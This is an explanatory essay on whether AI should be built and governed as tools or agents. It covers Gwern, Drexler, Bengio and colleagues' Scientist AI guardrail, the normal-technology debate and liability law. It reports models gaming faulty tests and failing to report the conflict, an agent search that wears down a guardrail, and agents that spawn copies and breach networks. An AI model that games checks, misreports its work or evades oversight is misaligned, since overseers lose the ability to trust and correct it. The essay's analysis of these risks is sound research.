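The essayist Gwern thinks most owners will like AIs that act as agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will be better products and better learners than tools.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose an AI system takes 30 seconds to choose an action and a person takes another 30 to approve it. Removing the person doubles the speed. If a better system needs only 3 seconds, removing the person cuts the total from 33 seconds to 3, which makes the process 11 times as fast. The temptation to drop human approval therefore grows as AI improves.

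Leaving decisions to a person may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the human players at first chose most of the moves and later picked among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People also want results more than advice. Someone who asks for driving directions would usually prefer to arrive without driving.

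Gwern argues that a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from and how long to think. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat would gain more from another cat than from another dog. A robot arm that moves at random may never grip anything, so a record of its movements may contain no successes to learn from. An arm that tries its best guess can improve on that guess. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it to positions that never came up in the human games.

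Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can act as a tool by only communicating, so it can match a tool when action is useless and outperform it when action helps. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. The proof also concerns only performance, and an agent that could behave like a tool may not do so when its owner wants it to.

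The argument about learning applies to more than agents that act in the world, which are the kind that matter here. Gwern counts it as an action when a neural network gives more weight to one part of a picture than another, or when a training program changes the size of its steps. These choices improve learning but affect nothing outside the computation. AlphaGo's self-play likewise had no effect outside Go. A system could have all these advantages and still do nothing when someone blocks its access to a website. The argument does support building agents that act in the world, but only where the data have to come from the world, as with the robot arm or a chemist's next experiment.

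### What developers built

By 2023, a common view was that both sides of the 2012 debate had been partly wrong. Language models could do far more kinds of task than people who predicted specialised tools had expected, but they did little on their own initiative, which surprised people who thought such general ability would require an agent. Others replied that developers would soon build agents anyway, and developers had done so by 2026.

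Karnofsky was right that the calculation can be separated from the action, since a language model with the same weights can answer a single question or run in a loop with software. But as some of his readers pointed out at the time, anyone with a capable tool can easily turn it into an agent, and plenty of people will want to. His forecast that tools would be the default did badly for this reason. Yudkowsky had already objected that much software acts without human approval, such as the stability control in a car or a program that trades shares in microseconds.

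Recent tests support Yudkowsky's point about reporting. In Ozer and Nti's study, the models that gamed the faulty tests usually recognised the conflict but mostly failed to report it clearly. This falls well short of the seductive plans that Armstrong feared, but a tool's safety depends on the reliability of its reports. No AI system had to trick its owner into making it an agent, as in Armstrong's later argument, because developers openly turned AI systems into agents.

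Gwern's economic argument has held up best. Experienced users of Anthropic's programming agent, for example, were less likely than new users to approve each step individually. His argument about learning has a mixed record. Language models acquired most of their general ability from fixed collections of text they did not help choose, and developers added reinforcement learning afterwards. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text but could imitate agents well, and Gwern later took this as a sign that the danger inside a tool was less theoretical than he had thought.

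The AI systems that companies chose to build are not necessarily the only kinds they could have built. Several researchers have since proposed designs that would keep AI capable without making its most capable part an agent.

### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that broad ability doesn't have to belong to a single mind-like agent. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform some task. The collection becomes general because one of its services is developing new ones, so when people need something no existing service can do, they use AI to build one that can. The collection can supply agents, but progress doesn't depend on them. AI can also speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself, because the improvements occur across many separate tools.

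Drexler uses translation as his example of a service that could be both safe and superhuman. A translation system might draw on very wide knowledge of the world and outperform every human translator, but its task would still be to translate. He argues that limiting a system's task doesn't require limiting its knowledge, and that strong optimization for a narrow task can itself constrain a system. Developers can also restrict the information and resources each service receives.

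Drexler argues that advice optimized for its results tends to manipulate the client's decision, but that advice optimized for its results given a particular decision need not. This is the second kind of scoring in the example of the operation. He concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing". On the economic argument, he holds that human oversight of design work adds value, and that competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. That seems plausible for strategy, but most of the approvals that users of programming agents skip concern small steps, where Amdahl's law fully applies.

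The models that companies sell today only partly fit this picture. Products combine separate components, but a single general model often does the translating, programming and planning, so its task has no fixed boundary. Drexler himself warns that services could still help people build dangerous agents and give more power to people with bad intentions. He also says that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a collection of services need further study. The earlier example of two agents with separate allowlists shows why, since agents that pass work to each other can do things neither could do alone.

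### Leaving most of the work to a predictor

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has defended the view that most of a capable AI system's abilities come from a static predictor. If he is right, the scaffolding around the model turns the system into an agent, and removing it leaves a tool. People can read and edit the scaffolding, unlike the model's weights.

This fits commercial models less well than it fits a language model trained only to predict text, because post-training may build some of the goal pursuit into the weights. Even training only on prediction carries a risk, because a model that learns to predict what people write also learns to write like people who want things.

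Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to remove both problems in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They develop the theory of Scientist AI, a design that keeps prediction and action in separate parts.

The first change is to the training data. Before training, a program rewrites every source so that each record is either an observed fact or a report that somebody said something. For example, the claim that the earth is constantly accelerating upward would appear as a record that the Flat Earth Society stated this in 2025. The predictor then has to judge from all the evidence whether the claim is true. This lets people ask what is true without getting an imitation of what someone would say.

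The predictor takes a statement, *y*, and some context, *x*, and returns Q(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true. Training pushes this estimate towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability one gets by starting with a broad range of possible explanations of the world, favouring simpler ones, and reweighting them by how well they account for the data. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because its answers depend only on its starting assumptions and the data, not on the effects of those answers, though it can still be wrong. A second component suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. The predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next.

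The scaffold is ordinary code that sends questions to the predictor and decides which answers to release. Before releasing an answer, it runs a check called a guardrail. It has the predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It then compares the two in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would increase the log-odds by at least a set threshold. Suppose that releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The log-odds would rise by about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer and a threshold of 1 would let it through. The decision depends on predicted consequences, but under a rule that people have written down and can inspect.

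### What consequence-invariance requires

Developers must train the predictor without regard to the consequences of its answers. Suppose the predictor announces that a bank will probably fail, the depositors panic, and the bank fails. If the developers chose between versions of the predictor by their accuracy in use, they would favour the version that caused the panic. Repeating this choice many times would select for predictors that make the world easier to predict.

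Consequence-invariance rules this out by forbidding any training that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of what its answers bring about, or what anyone expects or wants them to bring about. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers may also include what happened to the bank in later training data, as one more fact to explain. Like the learning methods that ignore interruptions, consequence-invariance withholds the signal that would teach a system to interfere.

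In the bank's case, a forecast of failure and a forecast of survival might each come true once people heard it. The predictor has no preference about which one they hear, and the scaffold selects one by an explicit rule, such as choosing the less harmful forecast.

Bengio and colleagues also state this mathematically. If σ is a relabelling that swaps possible futures that were equally probable beforehand and leaves the past unchanged, and J is the quantity that training minimises, then J(Q) must equal J(σQ), so that training can't favour one of these futures over another that was equally probable.

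In their example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published prediction slightly affects the direction. Swapping up and down is a permitted relabelling, so an invariant predictor must push as hard towards −5 from one side of zero as towards +5 from the other. It therefore can't steer the number to +5 from everywhere. It could still steer the number to zero, because the swap leaves zero where it is. Invariance protects only against steering towards outcomes that have an equally probable counterpart.

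### The safety argument

An honest aim doesn't guarantee an honest result, since training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that no single mistake could cause, such as a system slowly escaping human oversight. To bring one about, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger again and again, in ways that fit together. They group predictors by how far their answers are from the posterior and prove that

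probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. The case for a small C is that training which ignores consequences has no signal leading it towards dangerous predictors. The case for a small R is that coordinated errors are rare. The paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

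Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure shows how much depends on independence. A predictor that underrates gradual manipulation would probably make the same mistake in most of those conversations, so its errors would come from one fault rather than 10,000 separate ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that dangerous predictors may not be rare if training barely penalises the kind of error that causes harm. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

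The design also needs the posterior itself to be safe behind the guardrail. If the data don't reveal a hazard, even a perfectly honest predictor will let it through, and many individually acceptable answers may together cause harm. The argument doesn't cover misuse, most attacks through malicious questions, or interactions between several predictors. It also specifies what the program that rewrites the data must achieve but doesn't provide that program, so the proposal is still some way from a working system.

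### Whether competitive systems must be agents

Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer to Gwern. They argue that the predictor need not be less capable than an ordinary language model. It can estimate how likely it is that a given text continues with a particular word, which is what a language model does. In principle, the same architecture, data and computing power should therefore give similar ability, though they haven't tested this. The predictor could make forecasts and suggest scientific hypotheses without being an agent. If a task requires action, the scaffold can act, with the guardrail checking each step.

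The guardrail is a program, so it doesn't slow an agent down as much as a person would, which weakens the argument from Amdahl's law. The argument about learning is harder to answer. The predictor trains on a fixed dataset and can't collect more data during a run. People, or the scaffold, would have to collect it between runs, much as Karnofsky suggested. This might be enough for much of science, but a rival system that runs its own experiments as it learns could still outperform it.

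The larger difficulty is that, as the paper acknowledges, a system with an agent in its scaffold is an agent. The paper's guarantees cover only the predictor, not the system around it. Suppose that the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000, and an agent keeps proposing harmful actions until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 proposals gets through is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The agent's search finds the predictor's mistakes without any help from the predictor. This is another case of the nearest unblocked strategy, with the guardrail as the ban. Counting rejected proposals and stopping the agent after the first few would help more than a slightly better predictor.

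### Dangerous answers without an agent

A powerful search can also produce a dangerous plan even if no part of the system has goals. In a thought experiment circulated among AI safety researchers, a company builds a very good text predictor with no goals. A user who needs a lot of paperclips asks it for ideas, and it suggests buying them online. When he asks for something more creative, the predictor writes a short program that prompts a language model for ways to get paperclips, has the model write code for each idea, and runs the code.

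The predictor has learned to give good answers, and a program that tries many ideas at once is a good answer to the question. It isn't trying to become an agent or to escape. If the user tells it not to use itself in the program, it suggests using another model. The user gets an agent whose goal is to make paperclips only if he runs the program.

Later in the story, the program multiplies and improves itself until nobody can control it. That part is speculative, and such code might well crash soon after it starts. But the first part requires only a capable predictor and an ordinary request. Armstrong's tool recommended an agent because it counted itself among its owner's resources, and this predictor doesn't even need to do that. The predictor is inert in the sense used here, because it acts only when someone asks it a question, but the program its answer describes is not.

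Karnofsky's safeguard was that a person reads the answer before anything happens. That works in the story if the user reads and understands the code, but not in software that runs whatever code a model writes, as many agents now do. Drexler's services would limit the damage if the program could reach only a few of them. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose would suit this case better than a ban on agents, because it predicts what would happen if the answer were released, whatever its form. But it can block only harms that its designers have specified and that it can predict. If the user had asked for a cheaper way to make computer chips, the design might have seemed harmless enough to release, and someone else could have used the chips to build the agent.

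## Whether law and policy should treat AI as a tool

If someone runs a program that an AI system wrote for him and it does damage, a court can hold him responsible without deciding whether the system was a tool. How AI behaves and who should be responsible for it are separate questions. In England, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does even if he was careful, much as he might be for something dangerous stored in his garage. A private keeper also needs a licence and a secure enclosure, because tigers try to escape. A legislature could combine similar rules for AI, making people responsible for it as they are for their tools while requiring them to plan for a system that tries to escape its controls.

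Evidence that some AI systems get around restrictions therefore does not necessarily refute the claim that people should treat AI as a tool. Defenders of this claim argue that talking about AI in any other way lets people avoid blame, and that ordinary institutions can keep AI under control.

### Who takes the blame

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that people should not describe robots as persons or hold them responsible for what they do. People own robots and determine their goals, either directly or by deciding how the robots will learn, so blaming the robot excuses those people. Suppose a bank announces that its AI agent has closed 400 accounts by mistake. The announcement makes the agent sound responsible and doesn't mention whoever gave it the power to close accounts.

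Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant extended the argument to law in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). The European Parliament had suggested considering a legal status of "electronic persons" for some robots. The three warned that a company could avoid liability for harm by shifting it to an electronic person that had no money to pay compensation.

Margaryan has a similar worry about treating AI as humanity's competitor. She thinks this takes agency away from individuals and in practice gives it to the people who design and control the machines. She also rejects treating AI as a collaborator, because collaborators need comparable moral responsibility. In 1960 the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider imagined people setting the goals and judging the results while computers did the routine work, but he admitted that the people might end up serving the machines. Margaryan therefore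 warns those who accept the tool view against depending too heavily on their tools, because she thinks keeping people at the centre takes effort and nothing about the machines guarantees it.

These arguments don't require AI to be inert. But calling AI a tool can also help its makers avoid blame. When someone commits an assault with a hammer, nobody sues the hammer's manufacturer, because the attacker chose what to do with it. A company that sells an AI agent may claim the same protection, even though the agent chose the harmful step while its user was away. If "tool" means that people must answer for AI, lawmakers and courts still have to decide which people are responsible.

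### Slow diffusion and ordinary controls

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case that people can keep control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect society to have time to adjust because the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its use, which spreads slowly. In slides of the same title published by the World Bank, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, such as language models, from the products companies build with it and from people's adoption of those products.

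"AI as Normal Technology" cites about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason is that complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they'll be used. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and gave doctors too many false alarms. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each stage of testing on real roads had to be safe, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero needed only hours of play against itself.

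Narayanan and Kapoor also think there are many forms of control between locking an AI system up and having a person approve everything it does. Auditors can test a system before and during its use, and monitoring software can alert people when the system behaves unexpectedly. Engineers can follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on spam filters, browser warnings and staff training to stop fraudulent emails than on a model's refusal to write them. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the essay, controlling AI becomes a growing part of people's jobs.

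None of these measures depends on AI being inert. Least privilege and the earlier list of permitted operations can also limit an optimizer. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about whether such measures will be enough and whether people will have time to put them in place.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes both points. It argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, will determine how fast AI spreads. Shortly before the group's reply, a major website released an untested update to its chatbot, which began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly withdrew the chatbot, and when it returned, people went back to asking it factual questions.

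The AI Futures Project also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often with little involvement from their hospitals. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Buying a sepsis predictor takes meetings, contracts and training, whereas a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what is missing. The group thinks adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces matters most. AI companies are lightly regulated and already use their own latest models. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

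The two sides are partly measuring different things. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still chooses the treatment, while the 50 applications helped to decide what happened to people. AI advice can therefore spread quickly while institutions remain slow to hand over decisions. Yotzov and colleagues' survey is consistent with this, since the executives in it used AI only briefly each week. But an AI can go from advising to acting without any institution deciding that it should, as when experienced users of programming agents stop approving each step.

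The AI Futures Project accepts that control measures like auditing and monitoring are valuable while AI is near human level, and might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak, but it doubts that AI will stay weak. It borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password protects people from ordinary criminals but nothing protects them from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their staff are loyal. By analogy, the group thinks people will need AI systems with acceptable goals as well as barriers around them.

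The disagreement about control therefore rests on different forecasts of how quickly AI will advance. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a gradual increase in automation. If the first forecast is right, a list of permissions that can control today's systems may not be enough for later ones.

### What 2026 added

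The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face seems to count against the view that ordinary controls are enough, since the agents belonged to one of the companies that should know most about controlling them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better isolation and a properly tested evaluation were ordinary precautions too. They also expected a system that misread its commands to fail on minor work before anyone trusted it with something important. But a failed test protects people only if someone acts on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached the public even though METR caught it gaming its tasks in testing.

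Narayanan and Kapoor's own updates stress how unreliable agents remain. *At a glance* lists work from February 2026 on the gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably, and an essay from August arguing that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. That essay bears directly on the forecast of rapid self-improvement, though it rests on two case studies and describes their findings as early.

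In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* answered a critic who accepted that AI's economic effects looked normal so far but feared that it could quickly become dangerous in many new areas. He wanted extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. The paper sets out the costs of such measures and argues for resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. It also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance weakens the claim that people can remain in control, because the claim depends on institutions doing work that they have so far put off.

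The two sides agree on many policies. The AI Futures Project counts Narayanan and Kapoor as about "75% allies", since both sides support transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. They disagree about restrictions meant to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen. Narayanan and Kapoor object to limiting people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and think the available estimates of catastrophic risk have no sound basis. The AI Futures Project argues that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it did not exist. It points to early March 2020, when some people dismissed a pandemic as too speculative because the virus had not yet spread widely outside China.

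The case against extraordinary measures doesn't extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act defines AI systems partly by their autonomy and possible adaptiveness. Its recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, describe autonomy as some independence from human involvement and adaptiveness as the ability to learn and change in use. A system can meet the definition without being adaptive. Another recital states that AI should "serve as a tool for people". The Act thus holds people responsible for AI but rejects the assumption that AI is inert. It also treats human control as partly a matter of design, because Article 14 requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to be built so that people can oversee and stop them.

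The definition already applies, but Article 14 does not. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents. However, the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that this duty has important limits, and that regulators need to interpret it according to its purpose to prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face from going unreported.

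The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, and it treats AI as a product whose manufacturer is liable for harm caused by defects. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. If a robot lawnmower learns to cut closer and closer to the edge of a lawn and injures a child on the path, the manufacturer can't escape liability simply because nobody programmed that behaviour. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The injured person doesn't have to prove negligence but must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, although courts can presume some of this when the technology makes proof too difficult.

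The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Most AI products already in use therefore remain under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. Neither directive covers purely financial loss, so neither would help the shop whose customer-service agent split its refunds.

The United States Patent and Trademark Office's November 2025 guidance on inventorship describes AI systems as instruments of human inventors, comparable to laboratory equipment or research databases. It replaced guidance from 2024 that had used the test for joint inventors to judge whether a person working with AI had contributed enough. The office now asks whether a person conceived the invention, meaning that she formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. This treats AI as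 an artefact with no legal standing of its own, whether or not it is inert. If a chemist asks an AI agent for a new drug and it returns a finished molecule, calling the agent an instrument doesn't show that she conceived the molecule, so she may have no patentable invention.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after travelling, though it linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and replied that "it is still just a part of Air Canada's website". It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent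 misrepresentation. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it rejected the kind of argument that Bryson warned about.

None of these texts depends on AI being inert, so Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) overgeneralizes when it claims that existing governance assumes static products and human decision-makers. The AI Act, for instance, lets the developer of a high-risk system specify in advance how the system may change as it learns, and requires a new assessment for substantial changes outside that plan. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts similar plans for medical devices. The Brookings paper's point about speed is stronger, because an agent can act long before an official reads the report.

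California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, most closely resembles the rules for keeping a tiger. *How to Count AIs* notes that it requires leading AI companies to assess and mitigate the risk that a model will evade the control of its developer or user. An inert tool such as a hammer would not need such a rule, but the duty still falls entirely on the company.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would sometimes leave nobody to blame. People are normally responsible only for what they can foresee and control. If a machine goes wrong while its operator is following the instructions, the blame passes to the manufacturer, who designed its behaviour. But if the machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, even the manufacturer may be unable to predict or control what it does.

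Suppose a care home buys a robot that walks residents to dinner and learns to get them there sooner. After some months it starts using a ramp that is slippery in wet weather, and a resident falls. The staff followed the manual, and the manufacturer didn't know about the ramp. By Matthias's argument, neither knew enough about the robot's choice, or had enough control over it, to deserve the blame.

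The gap is often narrower than this suggests. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the ramp, but it could have predicted that a robot rewarded for speed would try new routes, and it chose to let the robot do so. People can be to blame for releasing a machine whose behaviour they can't predict. Compensation also doesn't always depend on blame. Under the new Product Liability Directive, the resident could recover compensation from the manufacturer if the robot was defective, even if everyone involved had been careful. The gap remains for criminal punishment, which usually requires a guilty state of mind, and for losses that strict liability doesn't cover.

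### Giving AI agents a legal identity

Even strict liability requires an identifiable defendant. *How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, describes a hypothetical case in 2030 in which a man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model, several free models and a mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The free models that explored the nearby networks no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

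Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification traces each action to a human being, much as banks must know their customers. Some legal scholars, including Jack Balkin and Ryan Calo, think the law only needs to divide rights and duties among people, and thin identification would be enough for that. "Thick" identification picks out the AI agents themselves, as units with stable goals, so that the law can give them incentives directly.

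They argue that making people pay for the harm their AI agents cause will not always prevent it, because people can't watch everything their agents do. If a Walmart employee commits murder, the law punishes the employee and does not rely on fining Walmart. An AI agent could also respond to penalties, whether or not it is conscious, because it already changes its plans when an option becomes less worthwhile or impossible. But the penalty has to fall on the agent that misbehaved. If Betty misbehaves and everyone punishes her identical twin Anna, Betty has no reason to stop unless she cares about Anna.

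The proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued, and a public register would list its owners. An AI manager would hold a digital key and could issue limited permissions to other AI systems, such as authority to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with the A-corp could check a permission against the register in a fraction of a second, and anything an AI system did under that permission would legally be the A-corp's act. This would solve the thin problem by leading investigators to the owners. For the thick problem, the proposal relies on financial incentives. If a manager gave its key to an AI system with different goals, that system would spend the company's funds on those goals. Managers would therefore have reason to choose carefully, and A-corps whose managers chose badly would go bankrupt.

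The thin part has considerable merit, and a government could adopt it while treating AI entirely as a tool, just as it requires number plates on cars while treating them as tools. The thick part is more doubtful. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib present a simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, but in Ozer and Nti's tests the threat of shutdown had no clear effect on gaming, while a clear instruction stopped it. An agent that responds to a fine may also look for a way to avoid paying it. The proposal ultimately makes registration compulsory because it assumes that AI systems will try to hide who did what.

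Bankruptcy also selects for A-corps that are good at holding on to resources. This is more like blind selection than the breeding of docile animals, and it is close to the unsupervised competition that worried even Boudry and Friederich. *How to Count AIs* answers related fears by arguing that courts could confiscate a dangerous A-corp's assets, that governments could tax A-corps, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping a rogue one. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki would instead ban algorithms from running businesses, because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime.

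### Whether an A-corp would shield its owners

The A-corp looks much like the shield that Bryson, Diamantis and Grant feared. The proposal gives owners limited liability, so they normally lose no more than they invest. Suppose an owner invests £10,000 in an A-corp, which finds a trick that earns £4,000 but does £50,000 of damage to other people. The owner withdraws the profit at once, and the victims have a one in ten chance of tracing the trick to the A-corp. If they can claim only the £10,000, the trick costs the owner £1,000 on average, and he gains £3,000 overall. If he is liable for all the damage, it costs him £5,000 on average, and he loses £1,000 overall.

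*How to Count AIs* answers that courts already make owners pay personally when a company has too little capital for its business or exists to hide a fraud, and that owners would remain liable for their own negligence and for any wrongdoing they ordered. It adds that limited liability would encourage people to register their agents, and that legislators could remove it if it proved too generous. These liability rules might make the owner in the example pay, since £10,000 is very little for a business that can do £50,000 of damage. But the victims would have to sue him and win, and he might plausibly claim that he knew nothing about the trick.

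If Air Canada had handed its customer service to an A-corp with C$500 in the bank instead of using its own chatbot, Moffatt's award would have exceeded everything the A-corp owned. Under the proposal, he could probably still have recovered the rest from the airline, because a company is bound by an agent that it authorises to deal with its customers. The pedestrian hit by an A-corp's delivery robot has no such relationship with anyone behind the A-corp. Requiring A-corps to hold a minimum amount of capital would help her. So would compulsory insurance like drivers', which would also give an insurer a financial reason to check what the robot was doing.
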